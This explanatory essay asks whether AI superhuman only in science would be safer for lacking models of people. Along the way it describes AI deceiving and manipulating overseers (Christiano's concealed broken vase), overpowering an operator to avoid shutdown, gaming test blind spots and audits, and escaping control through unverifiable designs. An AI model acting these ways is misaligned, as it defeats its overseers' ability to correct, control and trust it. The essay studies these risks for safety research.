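# Would AI Systems Superhuman Only in Science Be Safer Because They Need Not Understand or Persuade People?

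## What the argument claims and what it assumes

A domain-specific scientific superintelligence is an AI system that is far better than the best humans at one natural science or branch of mathematics, but not at most other things. Some AI researchers and company leaders argue that such a system would be safer than a general system, which can do most kinds of intellectual work, as today's leading language models can. They reason that chemistry or mathematics does not require understanding people or changing their minds, and that a system that can do neither lacks the most dangerous means of doing harm.

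Enzyme design illustrates the argument. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Some AI systems only design enzymes. A chemist enters a target reaction, and the system returns amino acid sequences that should fold into a protein able to drive it. Such a system is a biological design tool, a model trained on biological data, such as sequences or structures, that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. Its task does not depend on what anyone believes or wants. If a recycling company instead asks a general system to get a plastic-digesting enzyme designed, tested and adopted, the design step is the same, but much of the remaining work involves people.

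| Step | What success depends on | Other minds involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Settling what the enzyme is for | What the company wants, including what it has left unsaid | Yes |
| Designing the sequence | How proteins fold and bind | No |
| Making and testing it | Chemistry, plus suppliers and technicians willing to do the work | Partly; robots can take over some of it |
| Reading the measurements | Statistics and chemistry | No |
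| Getting money and official approval | What funders and regulators find convincing | Yes |
| Getting plants to use it | What managers believe, fear and are used to | Yes |

The social steps are not trivial. The geneticist George Church is chief scientist of Lila Sciences, which connects AI models to robotic laboratories. In the Lifespan Research Institute's interview *George Church on Building “Scientific Superintelligence”*, he named regulatory approval and funding among the bottlenecks science would still face if the company's plans succeeded. The argument for science-only systems leaves these steps to people, so a chemist, for example, would still have to persuade the regulator.

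Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, gave an early version of the argument in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an undated encyclopedia page about an AI that understands material objects and technology but models minds only crudely. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged safety researchers to work on systems that do not model people. By 2020 the idea was known as STEM AI, meaning a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Company leaders took up a looser version. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), for example, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI, that domain-specific systems pose less severe problems of alignment and containment. Two later works favour specialised systems for other reasons. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites cost and energy, and *AI Must Embrace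 Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites performance.

### The basic terms

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their behaviour from that. A system with this ability could infer that a technician thinks a sample is sterile and so will not test it again. The term "human model" is broader and covers whatever a system has learned that lets it predict people's judgements, preferences or behaviour, even if it does not represent their beliefs. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a machine-learning model that predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

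Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not. An accurate cost comparison that convinces a plant manager to switch enzymes is persuasion. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. The same comparison would be manipulation if it left out the failed trials and arrived an hour before the budget deadline, leaving the manager no time to ask about them.

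An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. One example is a program that is given the goal of a tenfold gain in enzyme activity, plans experiments, runs them on laboratory robots and revises its plan based on the results. The enzyme designer is not an agent, because it returns a sequence and stops. An agent might acquire an instrumental goal, which is an aim that helps with almost any other aim, such as getting more computing time, which would help it design either an enzyme or a battery. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) states the general thesis, known as instrumental convergence, that an agent pursuing any final aim single-mindedly enough is likely to gather resources, keep itself running and resist attempts to stop it, since all of these help with nearly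 any objective. The thesis does not mention social skill, and people become relevant to it when they could keep the agent from getting something it needs.

Misuse is harm done by people who use a system for a harmful purpose, as when a poisoner asks a protein designer for a more stable toxin. Loss of control is harm done by a system that pursues aims its operators did not intend, when they cannot stop it. An example is a laboratory agent that copies itself to outside computers and keeps ordering dangerous experiments after its operators try to shut it down. Official risk assessments separate the two. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises a scheme that puts misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions".

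Definitions of "loss of control" vary. Uuk and colleagues apply the term to any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, though their assessment focuses on systems that seek power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the measures meant to restrain it, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any resistance from the system. The argument for science-only systems is mostly about the active form. A society could still come to depend passively on a system limited to chemistry for its decisions about chemistry.

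### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. The gravest risks of general systems run through modelling and influencing people.
2. Advancing a natural science does not need those abilities.
3. Developers can train a system to excel at science without its gaining those abilities, and it can stay that way.
4. The dangers that remain are smaller or easier to manage.
5. Such a system would be useful enough that developers would build it instead of a general one.

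Premises 1 to 3 imply only that a science-only system would lack the abilities behind the gravest risks. The conclusion that it would be safer overall also requires premise 4. Premise 5 extends the conclusion from a single system to the world. A reader who accepted the first four premises but rejected the fifth would expect science-only systems to arrive alongside general ones, removing none of the risks that general systems pose.

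Premise 1 has respectable support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists theory of mind, persuasion and deception among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying he expects AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. But the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues draw from threat models give the premise more mixed support. Persuasion and strategic deception are plainly social, but agency, self-preservation, autonomous replication and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) are not. Goal misgeneralisation (carrying the wrong goal into new situations) and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) need not involve other minds either.

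Counting properties is of little use, because they work in combination. An agent that tries to preserve itself may fail unless it can also deceive the people watching it. Premise 1 therefore has to mean that the other properties seldom lead to catastrophe without social abilities. The obvious alternative route to catastrophe is through software, since a system that can find flaws in computer code may be able to escape its restrictions without considering what its operators think.

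Whether Premise 2 is true depends on what "advancing a science" covers. The enzyme example supports the premise if the phrase covers only finding results, since folding and binding are facts about molecules. If it also covers getting results tested and used, the premise fails for half the rows of the table. The argument therefore depends on the narrower reading, but that reading leaves the slow social steps to people. Whether the premise holds also depends on the field. Kumar and Garrabrant count theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as complex tasks that do not depend on human preferences, but they doubt that anyone could even specify a good city transit system without modelling its riders. Medicine falls between these cases, because a diagnosis often starts from what a patient chooses to report.

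Premise 3 is separate from premise 2 because a system trained to do science may still gain abilities that science does not need. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, warns that an AI could pick up persuasion, deception and programming from human data, and scientific papers are human data. Premise 3 must also hold over time, although further training, new tools or a connection to other systems could each supply what the original training left out. Some of the case for specialisation also makes premise 3 less plausible. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* measures progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, and a system that excelled by that measure would be unlikely to stay ignorant of anything.

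Premise 4 is a comparison, and two considerations weigh against it. The first is misuse, since a system that designs proteins does not need to understand people to design a toxin for a malicious user. The second is the loss of a form of control. Uuk and colleagues adopt a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that includes control through intention, in which the system models what its operators mean and acts on that instead of on their literal words. A system without a model of people cannot do this. Its operators would have to write down everything they wanted and everything they wanted it to avoid, and Kumar and Garrabrant, who favour research on such systems, concede that explicit specifications are fragile and usually leave out something people care about. Leaving out a model of people therefore removes a safeguard as well as a danger. How much this matters depends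 on the task, because "prove this theorem" leaves far less unsaid than "clean up this river".

Premise 5 concerns what developers, customers and governments would choose. The industry's stated aims count against it. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the leading companies aim to build AI general enough for everything from theoretical physics to "deftly navigating social environments". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on Arbital that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety.

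The size of that loss is open to dispute. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that the promise of a superintelligence curing cancer does not hold up under scrutiny. If she is right, giving up general systems would mean losing less than their makers advertise. But the benefits advertised for a narrow medical system would need the same scrutiny.

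### Three meanings of "domain-specific"

"Domain-specific AI" may mean a system trained on one field's data, a system capable in only one field, or a system used in one field.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* uses the phrase to refer to how a system is trained. Its "domain-specific superintelligence" consists of many expert modules, each confined to curated text and a formal description of its subject. Developers can also approach this result by data filtering, which means removing material on a subject from a broader set of training data so that the model does not learn it.

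*AI as IA* (2025) takes the argument's sense of ability from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That sense covers systems that vastly surpass human performance in a particular domain but cannot be applied outside it. The paper's examples are Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi.

A system is domain-specific only in deployment when, for example, a chemical company gives a general language model a chemistry interface and instructs it to decline other requests. The model still has everything it learned about people. The restriction only limits how the model is used, and a clever prompt or a change of settings may lift it.

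Only training and ability bear on the argument, because Premise 3 is about what a system cannot do, and limiting a system's deployment does not change its abilities. Deployment limits may well reduce risk, but developers can apply them to any general system, so they give no reason to prefer a narrow one. Narrow training data is supposed to produce narrow ability, but whether it does is an empirical question. Even a training set made up only of biology papers contains a great deal of prose that people wrote to convince reviewers. A developer might also produce narrow ability in another way, such as by training a model broadly and then removing its knowledge of people.

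Real projects can be hard to classify as narrow or general. Church describes Lila's aim as "Scientific, not general superintelligence", and calls a narrow focus the first step in pursuing it responsibly. But on its page *LILA's ADVANCED AI*, the company promises intelligence that improves "across all of science, not just one domain". Church says its system joins separate models for each scientific enterprise to a language model through which people talk to it. The separate models may well be narrow in both training and ability, but the language model is the part most likely to know something about people, so any judgment of the whole system has to include it. The modules in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* may also be narrow individually but not as a group, because they are meant to find one another and collaborate. In one example, a hospital's agent, an insurer's and a patient's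 arrange an appointment together.

Breadth is also distinct from social skill and from having goals of one's own, though the three are easy to confuse. Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and a system can have one of these without the rest. Social skill varies separately from all three. A sales chatbot can be narrow and socially adept. A chemistry agent can be narrow and very bad with people, yet still pursue its target relentlessly. A general language model that answers one question at a time is broad and knows a lot about people, but in that use it doesn't pursue a project across questions.

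Church defends narrowness by comparing the danger to that of giving a group of people total power, infinite resources and no guidance. This comparison is about power and goals more than breadth, which shows how easily the two concerns are confused. If the enzyme-designing system is safe because it returns a sequence and stops, then its ignorance of people contributes nothing to its safety, and somebody could make it dangerous by giving it a goal and a laboratory without teaching it anything about people.

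## Theoretical arguments that a system ignorant of people is safer

Premise 1 is that the gravest risks of general systems arise through modelling and influencing people. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues for this mainly by discussing a "behaviorist genie", an AI that may model minds only with an approved set of simple models. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user, and "behaviorist" alludes to the psychologists who studied behaviour without discussing what went on inside people's heads. Such an AI might represent a technician as someone who arrives at nine and refills the reagent bottles, but not as someone who suspects that the machine is misreporting its results.

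Yudkowsky hopes that keeping an AI from modeling minds well, including its own, would reduce several dangers. The most familiar is that the AI might deceive or manipulate its programmers. Another is "mindcrime", in which an AI models a person in such detail that the model is itself conscious and can suffer. The restricted AI would also find it harder to redesign itself into something more capable. And it could not reason in detail about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, whose imagined threats might otherwise influence its decisions.

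A domain-specific scientific superintelligence might not have all these benefits. A system that excelled at the mathematics of machine learning could know nothing about people and still be very good at improving AI systems, including itself. Yudkowsky's genie is safer in this respect because it lacks knowledge of artificial minds as well as human ones.

One of the two ways Arbital describes to build such an AI is a cleanly designed system, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a problem starts to involve minds and hands it over to the approved models. Its designers would need a reliable way to tell when it was modelling a human, even as a hidden part of something else. A forecast of nitrate levels in a river, for instance, depends partly on when farmers decide to spread fertiliser. To rule out mindcrime, the designers would also need a test with no loopholes that certifies that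 a computation is not a person, and the test would have to pass enough harmless computations for the AI to function. The restriction would also have to survive the AI's changes to itself, although an AI trying to predict rivers accurately may have a reason to drop it.

The other design is an AI that runs on known algorithms, does not improve itself and has a carefully limited set of abilities. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI studied it, and never approve the manipulation of programmers as a subject. This requires less theory but a great deal of vigilance, because someone would have to check every attempt to open a new subject involving people, even if the AI made one every second. Yudkowsky thinks that under either design, developers would still have to solve most of the problem of corrigibility (making an AI that accepts correction and shutdown), though the restriction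 might make this significantly easier.

### Independent audits

*Thoughts on Human Models* adds a reason to keep a system ignorant of people that applies even if the system never tries to deceive anyone. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who want an AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first run it on invented data for an ordinary city, then on data for a much stranger one. They read the resulting designs and the metrics and arguments supporting them, and everything looks reasonable. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should now trust the AI with the real city depends on whether it has a human model.

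If the AI knows about tracks, capacities and costs but not about what planners like, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI had little else to base it on. An AI that can predict what planners will approve can also make a design look good directly. When a bad design that looks good is easier to find than a good one, the AI will tend to find the bad one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to an exam, where a student's mark reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied the material, but only skill at passing exams if the student studied nothing but past papers. In the second case, the higher the mark, the less anyone can learn from it about anything else.

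To illustrate, suppose an AI produces 100 designs, of which 50 are good, and 90% of the good ones look good to the engineers. If the AI has no model of people, perhaps only 10% of the bad ones look good. The engineers then approve 45 good designs and 5 bad ones, so 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI has learned what pleases judges, and 80% of its bad designs look good, the engineers approve 45 good designs and 40 bad ones, so only about 53% of the approved designs are good. That is barely better than the 50% they would get by approving every design without an audit.

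On a hard task, good designs may be much rarer than one in two, and then the same audits are worth less:

| Share of all designs that are good | Approved design is good, if 10% of bad ones look good | Approved design is good, if 80% of bad ones look good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.11 |

A human model might also help the AI produce more good designs, especially of things people will use. But if 80% of bad designs look good, about 89% of all designs would have to be good to justify the original confidence of 0.90 in an approved design.

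Ignorance does not make an audit fully independent. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that engineers who reject a design will debug the system and try again, and that this process favours systems whose flaws the audit misses. If debugging fixes 30 of the ignorant AI's 45 visibly bad designs and hides the flaws in the other 15, the engineers will approve 75 good designs and 20 bad ones, and their confidence in an approved design should fall from 0.90 to 0.79. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker than that of a human model. Debugging selects for approval only when engineers revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can aim for approval with every design.

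The audit argument assumes that people check a system's work by judging it, but much of science has other checks. A chemist can measure how fast an enzyme works in a test tube, and a computer can verify a formal proof. Knowing what chemists like will not change the measurement. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks like transit design, where engineers must largely judge a plan by how it looks, but these tasks are also the hardest to specify without modelling people. It applies in part to science because tests cover only what somebody thought to measure. People must still judge whether a week of tests shows that an enzyme is safe to release into a river.

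### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

Developers may also implement a sound theory of safe AI badly. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that such mistakes would do less damage if the system knew little about people. Suppose developers intend an AI to do one bounded task, but an error leaves it maximising some quantity without limit. It would be better if that quantity were abstract, such as puzzles solved, than if it were tied to human preferences. In their toy example, a flipped sign makes the AI minimise the quantity instead. It would then leave puzzles unsolved if the quantity was puzzles solved, but seek out whatever people would hate most if it was the satisfaction of human preferences.

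Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, recommends that early AI systems never contain a full description of human values. He observes that an AI that maximises such a description, V, is one small error away from an AI that maximises −V, whose preferred outcomes would be worse than death. He thinks that adding a decoy to the AI's goals would not protect against this error. The decoy, such as a particular string of characters on a piece of paper, would be defined as the worst thing that could happen, so that an AI with a flipped sign would fill the universe with harmless scraps of paper. But a correctly working AI would realise that nobody would ever produce the decoy if its goals did not mention it, so it would leave the decoy out when it designed its successor.

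If an AI values human welfare, another party can try to coerce it by threatening to harm people. That party could also threaten an AI that cares only about theorems, but the threat would involve theorems rather than harm to people.

These arguments concern the worst conceivable outcomes more than the most probable ones. Yudkowsky himself holds that any AI powerful enough to save the world is a small error away from one that destroys it, and leaving out human values does not change that. The arguments also apply to only some systems that have human models. A program that predicts which advertisement a shopper will click has a human model, but it does not identify the worst fate a person could suffer. Yudkowsky allows that even a system trained on people's judgements might avoid the problem if the people labelling its examples gave death and anything worse the same label.

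Kumar and Garrabrant's point about manipulation bears more directly on premise 1. A faulty system might break into computers, hide its activities or manipulate its operators, and a good psychological model would help with all of these. The system could use it to predict which mistakes people are likely to make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to what it does. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes modelling people as very close to manipulating them "in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that does one into a system that does the other. For example, a system that can predict how an operator will react to each of ten messages could start steering the operator simply by choosing messages based on those predictions.

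Kumar and Garrabrant's remaining concerns arise only if a human model is detailed enough to resemble a person. One is mindcrime, the possibility that the model itself could suffer. The other is that a system might predict a goal-directed person by running a process that is itself goal-directed and might pursue aims nobody intended. They think modelling people raises this second risk only slightly. Both concerns are reasons to avoid detailed simulations of people, but they don't count much against cruder knowledge, such as a table of how often planners approve of trams, which cannot suffer or form plans.

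### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) compares STEM AI with ten other designs on four criteria. Under the STEM AI proposal, developers would train the model only on abstract science problems and use transparency tools to inspect its internal computations, making sure it never considers anything outside that domain.

| Criterion | Question | Hubinger's verdict on STEM AI |
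|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would people like a model that really pursued its training objective? | Probably not, because the best such models would have instrumental goals that set them against people |
| Inner alignment | Can the training procedure guarantee what the model actually tries to do? | Unclear, because confining the model's attention to the sandbox is not enough |
| Training competitiveness | Could a leading team afford to train it without losing its lead? | It depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics |
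| Performance competitiveness | Would it do what people want advanced AI for? | A major weakness, although protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous benefits |

Hubinger's assessment of outer alignment poses a problem for premise 1, because the conflict he expects in the limit comes from instrumental goals, which a model can have without any social skill. He hopes developers can prevent this conflict in practice, and that doing so would be considerably easier if the system had no model of humans.

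His doubt about inner alignment is that a sandboxed model that reasons only about mathematics could still create other models, and those might reason about the outside world. Suppose a team asks a STEM AI for the best method of predicting sequences of numbers, and it designs a learning program. If a bank then runs that program on share prices, the program may well begin to model traders. The transparency tools would not have detected a problem, because the STEM AI reasoned only about sequences.

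Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to keep the model from optimising internally, by which he means searching through options for the one that best serves an objective. Or they could make any such search "myopic", so that the model picks its answer by a fixed standard and ignores the answer's later effects. Both remedies restrict how the model pursues goals rather than what it knows about people. In Hubinger's account, ignorance of people helps mainly by making these remedies easier to enforce, because a model that represents agents such as humans is more likely to become an agent itself.

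STEM AI's performance limits matter for safety as well as sales. Developers expect to use early advanced systems to help align later ones, and Hubinger notes that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that could not do this. Aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them, and STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it does not. Its inventions might therefore make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. Hubinger suggests using STEM AI to develop technologies that could help with alignment indirectly, such as whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer), but doubts that this would work. However, he adds that STEM AI's benefits might give a project enough of a lead to invest heavily in aligning other systems.

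Yudkowsky is less hopeful in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that safe but limited systems in general do nothing to stop another developer from building a dangerous one six months later. This objection concerns premise 5, which is about what the rest of the world builds, rather than the safety of the limited system.

### Overseeing the system's reasoning

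By 2021 Garrabrant had come to think that his essay with Kumar had left out the best reason for avoiding human models. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a superhuman system and tell its thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people, but he saw no prospect of their telling legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones. A system trying to explain a result clearly and one trying to get a false result past its overseers would both work out what the overseers know, expect and are likely to check, but would use the answer differently. If a system is not supposed to think about people at all, its overseers can treat any such thought as a warning sign.

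The line between thinking about people and thinking about other things is hard to draw. A system could reason about agents in general, as game theory does, without knowing that humans exist, and it might then devise strategies against whoever controls its computer. Garrabrant considered such reasoning less dangerous than reasoning about humans but still worrying, and he was unsure whether very powerful problem-solving was possible without it. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that a ban on thinking about people should probably cover agents in general. A ban that broad would exclude game theory and parts of evolutionary biology, so it would limit even a purely scientific system.

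Shah's main reply was that keeping a system ignorant of people means giving up an important kind of oversight. Developers can reward a system only for its results, such as correct predictions, or they can also have people judge its reasoning. Judging the reasoning is a safeguard, because a system rewarded only for results may reach them by methods nobody wanted. But the judgements also carry information about the judges, which the system is likely to learn in order to satisfy them.

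Garrabrant largely agreed with this and had raised a version of it himself. Shah guessed, using a number he admitted making up, that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people as it would otherwise have. For a marketing system, he put the increase at about 1%, since it would already know so much about people. The choice between ignorance and oversight is therefore hardest for the systems that could most plausibly stay ignorant. Close oversight would also give a physics system a partial model of people, and Kumar and Garrabrant advise developers to build systems that model people either very well or not at all. Their essay suggests replacing human feedback with an algorithm where possible. This is easy enough for mathematical results, but an algorithm can judge reasoning only if somebody can specify good reasoning without relying on human judgement.

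The two researchers differed mainly in how far they trusted oversight. Shah expected it to work well enough that a system would learn something about its overseers without manipulating them, and he thought this approach was at least a hundred times more likely to succeed than a plan built on ignorance. Garrabrant was far more pessimistic about oversight, but he did not claim to know that ignorance was safer. A system that discovered for itself how to reason about physics might do so in ways no human could follow, which is a separate danger. He argued that the two approaches fail in different ways and that researchers had neglected one of them. Shah still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, and he accepted that a moderately superhuman science system might be safer if it did not know about people. He doubted this would hold for much more capable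 systems, which might start learning about people on their own.

### Christiano's "deeper fault" objection

In his comment on Arbital, Christiano questioned whether an AI's ignorance of people would help even while it lasted. He found it hard to imagine a point when developers had more or less solved the control of AI but would be in trouble if the AI began to think about people. He wrote that such trouble would indicate "something deeply wrong that will probably bite you one way or another".

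Christiano's later comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022) suggests what the fault might be. He imagines an assistant that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It can tell the owner, clean up without mentioning it, make a feeble attempt to hide the evidence, or buy a matching vase and support the deception with elaborate lies. An owner who understood what was happening would like each option less than the one before. But an owner who falls for the elaborate lies sees nothing wrong and rates that option highest. Training on the owner's ratings can therefore reward both honesty and successful deceit while penalising clumsy deceit.

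An AI that knew nothing about people could not tell elaborate lies. But if training still produced an AI that does whatever earns the highest rating, its ignorance would prevent only one way of cheating. In another of Christiano's examples, an AI has to turn itself off. It can comply, or it can overpower the operator to prevent a low rating. Overpowering the operator may depend more on engineering than on understanding people.

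This objection is most damaging to anyone who offers ignorance as a substitute for control, which Yudkowsky did not. Ignorance could still be worth having as a second barrier, just as laboratories that handle dangerous viruses have airlocks in case a protective suit tears. But the comparison works only if the barriers fail independently, and an AI searching for high ratings might look for a way around the second barrier, which a virus does not do. The disagreement is therefore about whether many systems would manipulate people if they could but would otherwise do no serious harm. Kumar and Garrabrant's engineers, who are not sure they have solved the safety problem but are confident enough to try, may be dealing with such a system. Christiano evidently thinks such systems would be rare.

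### Harm without persuasion

How rare they are depends on how much harm a system with unintended aims could do by technical means alone. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* attributes the danger to scientific ability itself. It warns of "STEM-capable" general intelligence, meaning whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory even though evolution never selected them for either. This warning is about general systems, so it does not automatically extend to a system that can do only chemistry. Still, the essay identifies dangerous systems by their scientific ability and does not mention persuasion.

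In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that a general system much smarter than humans could probably escape human control even if all it could do was produce outputs that people look at. He adds that this is especially true of a system trained on terabytes of internet text, compared with one kept ignorant of where its code and training came from. This implies that ignorance makes some difference to the risk.

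A simpler route to harm is a design whose effects nobody can check. Suppose a company asks a science-only system for a bacterium that digests waste plastic in closed tanks. The system proposes one, and it passes a month of tests. But the bacterium also survives outdoors, where over several years it spreads and starts to digest water pipes and cable insulation. If the system was only returning the best match to the request, this is an accident caused by an incomplete specification. If it had acquired the aim of digesting as much plastic as possible, the escape serves that aim. Either way, the system did not have to persuade anyone, because the company had already asked for a bacterium. It also did not need to know that people exist or that they would object.

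Such a system could also learn the tests' blind spots without a model of people. If developers train it on the results of month-long tests, a design that goes wrong in the first week scores low, but one that goes wrong only after a year scores high. The system can learn this pattern just as it learns facts about bacteria, and when the test is an instrument reading, it does so without learning anything about people's judgement or behaviour.

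This also weakens the audit argument, even if the system never learns to flatter its auditors. The earlier example assumed that auditors could usually recognise a bad design, so that only 10% of bad designs looked good to them. But a domain-specific scientific superintelligence is by definition far better at its subject than they are. If its designs are so complicated that 70% of the bad ones look good, the auditors in that example will approve 45 good designs and 35 bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.56, barely better than the 0.53 for the system that had learned to please its judges.

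Christiano illustrates the resulting choice with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject whatever they do not understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them. Small-scale testing helps when a design's effects appear quickly and stay local, but it helps much less with something that reproduces.

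Ignorance of people would still handicap a system whose plans required it to overcome resistance. People would notice the failing pipes, trace the bacterium, shut the system down and look for a way to kill the bacterium. A system that could not model people would foresee none of this and could prepare only in general ways, such as by making the bacterium hardy. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for harms that unfold in many steps, any of which people could interrupt, and least plausible for harms that are irreversible by the time anyone notices them. *AGI Ruin* describes an extreme case, in which an AI uses nanotechnology to kill everyone before they know they are in a battle. The AI would first have to get the technology built, but after that its ability to predict people's reactions would hardly matter.

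## Theoretical arguments about whether science can be mastered without learning about people

An AI's ignorance of people can make it safer only if the AI can do good science without knowing about them (premise 2) and doesn't learn about them in the process (premise 3). Both premises are more plausible for some scientific work than for other work, and the field is only a rough guide to how plausible they are.

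### How much each science involves people

In his 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, Shah used a scale from 0 to 10 for how much an AI system models people. He thought a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. An AI that writes advertisements will learn a lot about shoppers even if its only feedback is a sales figure. An AI that solves differential equations will learn little about people even if a mathematician marks its answers. The source of feedback matters more, as he had conceded about physics, when the feedback is on the AI's reasoning and the task itself reveals little about people.

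Tasks within a field can differ more than the fields themselves:

| Field | Work that needs little knowledge of people | Work that needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Finding a proof that a computer can check | Deciding which theorems are worth proving |
| Physics | Calculating how a plasma behaves | Planning an experiment that many laboratories will share |
| Chemistry | Predicting the products of a reaction | Devising a process that factory staff can run safely |
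| Biology | Predicting a protein's shape | Explaining how a crop disease spreads between farms |
| Medicine | Predicting how tightly a drug binds to its target | Finding out whether a treatment relieves depression |

The work in the last column matters more towards the bottom of the table. A proof is finished once a computer has verified it, but a treatment for depression works only if patients feel better, which researchers usually have to learn from what patients tell them.

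Shah considered it almost certain that AI could do some superhuman science without modelling people, and gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. But he would have bet against training an AI this way to reason well about science in general. Such an AI would need something like evolution to discover how to reason, and learning from humans is much easier. Garrabrant replied that developers could draw on theories of ideal decision-making instead of copying people, and might be able to turn some practical problems into formal ones, as precisely defined as the game of Go. He admitted that he didn't know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner. Premise 2 is therefore fairly secure for single tasks. But human reasoning is the easiest training material for a system that can take on any problem in a science, which puts premise 3 in doubt.

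Even mathematics involves people when someone wants to use the results. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, note that a mathematical AI might have to invent a new notation for humans to follow its extremely complicated results. They compare this to Feynman diagrams, the line drawings that let physicists apply their intuition to particle collisions. To choose such a notation, the AI would need some idea of what humans find intuitive.

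### Leaving the human steps to scientists

A developer could respond by giving the AI only the steps that don't involve people. Choosing problems is easy to divide this way. A health ministry can decide that malaria matters more than baldness and ask the AI for a molecule that blocks a certain parasite protein. The AI will still face many smaller choices, such as which of 200 unexpected measurements to follow up, but it can rank the options by how much each would improve its predictions.

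Judging published claims is harder to separate from learning about people. Suppose twenty teams test a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of finding an effect by luck, so that on average one team will. If a journal publishes that result and the other nineteen teams don't publish theirs, the literature contains one favourable trial and nothing against it. A human reader who knows how scientific careers work will be suspicious. An AI could learn to be suspicious from the numbers alone, by noticing that reported effects tend to shrink when somebody repeats the experiment. Strictly, this is a human model, since it predicts something about how researchers behave, but it would be of little use for deceiving an operator. Laboratories could also avoid the problem by repeating the important experiments themselves.

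Planning a clinical trial requires estimating how many patients will stop taking the drug. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% among people who take it, but 40% of the patients in the treatment group stop early and get no benefit. The recovery rate in that group is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%, so the trial has to detect a difference of 12 percentage points instead of 20, which takes nearly three times as many patients. But a human statistician can estimate the 40% and give it to the AI, which then learns nothing about why people stop taking pills. People can also secure the funding and approval, as the basic argument for science-only systems already assumes.

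This division limits how much AI can speed up a project. If people do a share *h* of the work at their usual pace and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole project runs 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. If people do a fifth of the work, even an infinitely fast AI makes the project only five times faster. Barnett and Gillen are concerned with AI that could speed up research about thirtyfold, which would leave people only about 3% of the work. As AI speeds up the technical steps, the human steps take up a larger share of the total time, so developers have more reason to automate them too.

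### How information about people gets into scientific data

Even if scientists do all the steps that involve people, the AI may learn about people from its data. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns that even tasks that seem independent of humans reveal at least a little about the human motives behind them. For example, a collection of abstract puzzles contains information about its designers, especially if they meant the puzzles to represent practical problems.

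The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures measured in laboratories, shows how scientific data can reveal things about people even without any prose. Suppose a developer deletes every name, date and citation and leaves only the amino acid sequences and the positions of the atoms. Human proteins are still the largest group, although humans are one species among millions. Lysozyme from hens' eggs appears repeatedly because it is cheap and crystallises easily. Proteins from HIV and from the virus that causes COVID-19 also appear repeatedly, often with different small molecules bound in the same pocket. Many sequences include a run of six or more histidines, which biochemists add because it sticks to nickel and makes the protein easier to purify. A sufficiently capable reader could conclude that something outside the archive chooses the proteins, is especially interested in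 one species and is trying to block the proteins of certain viruses.

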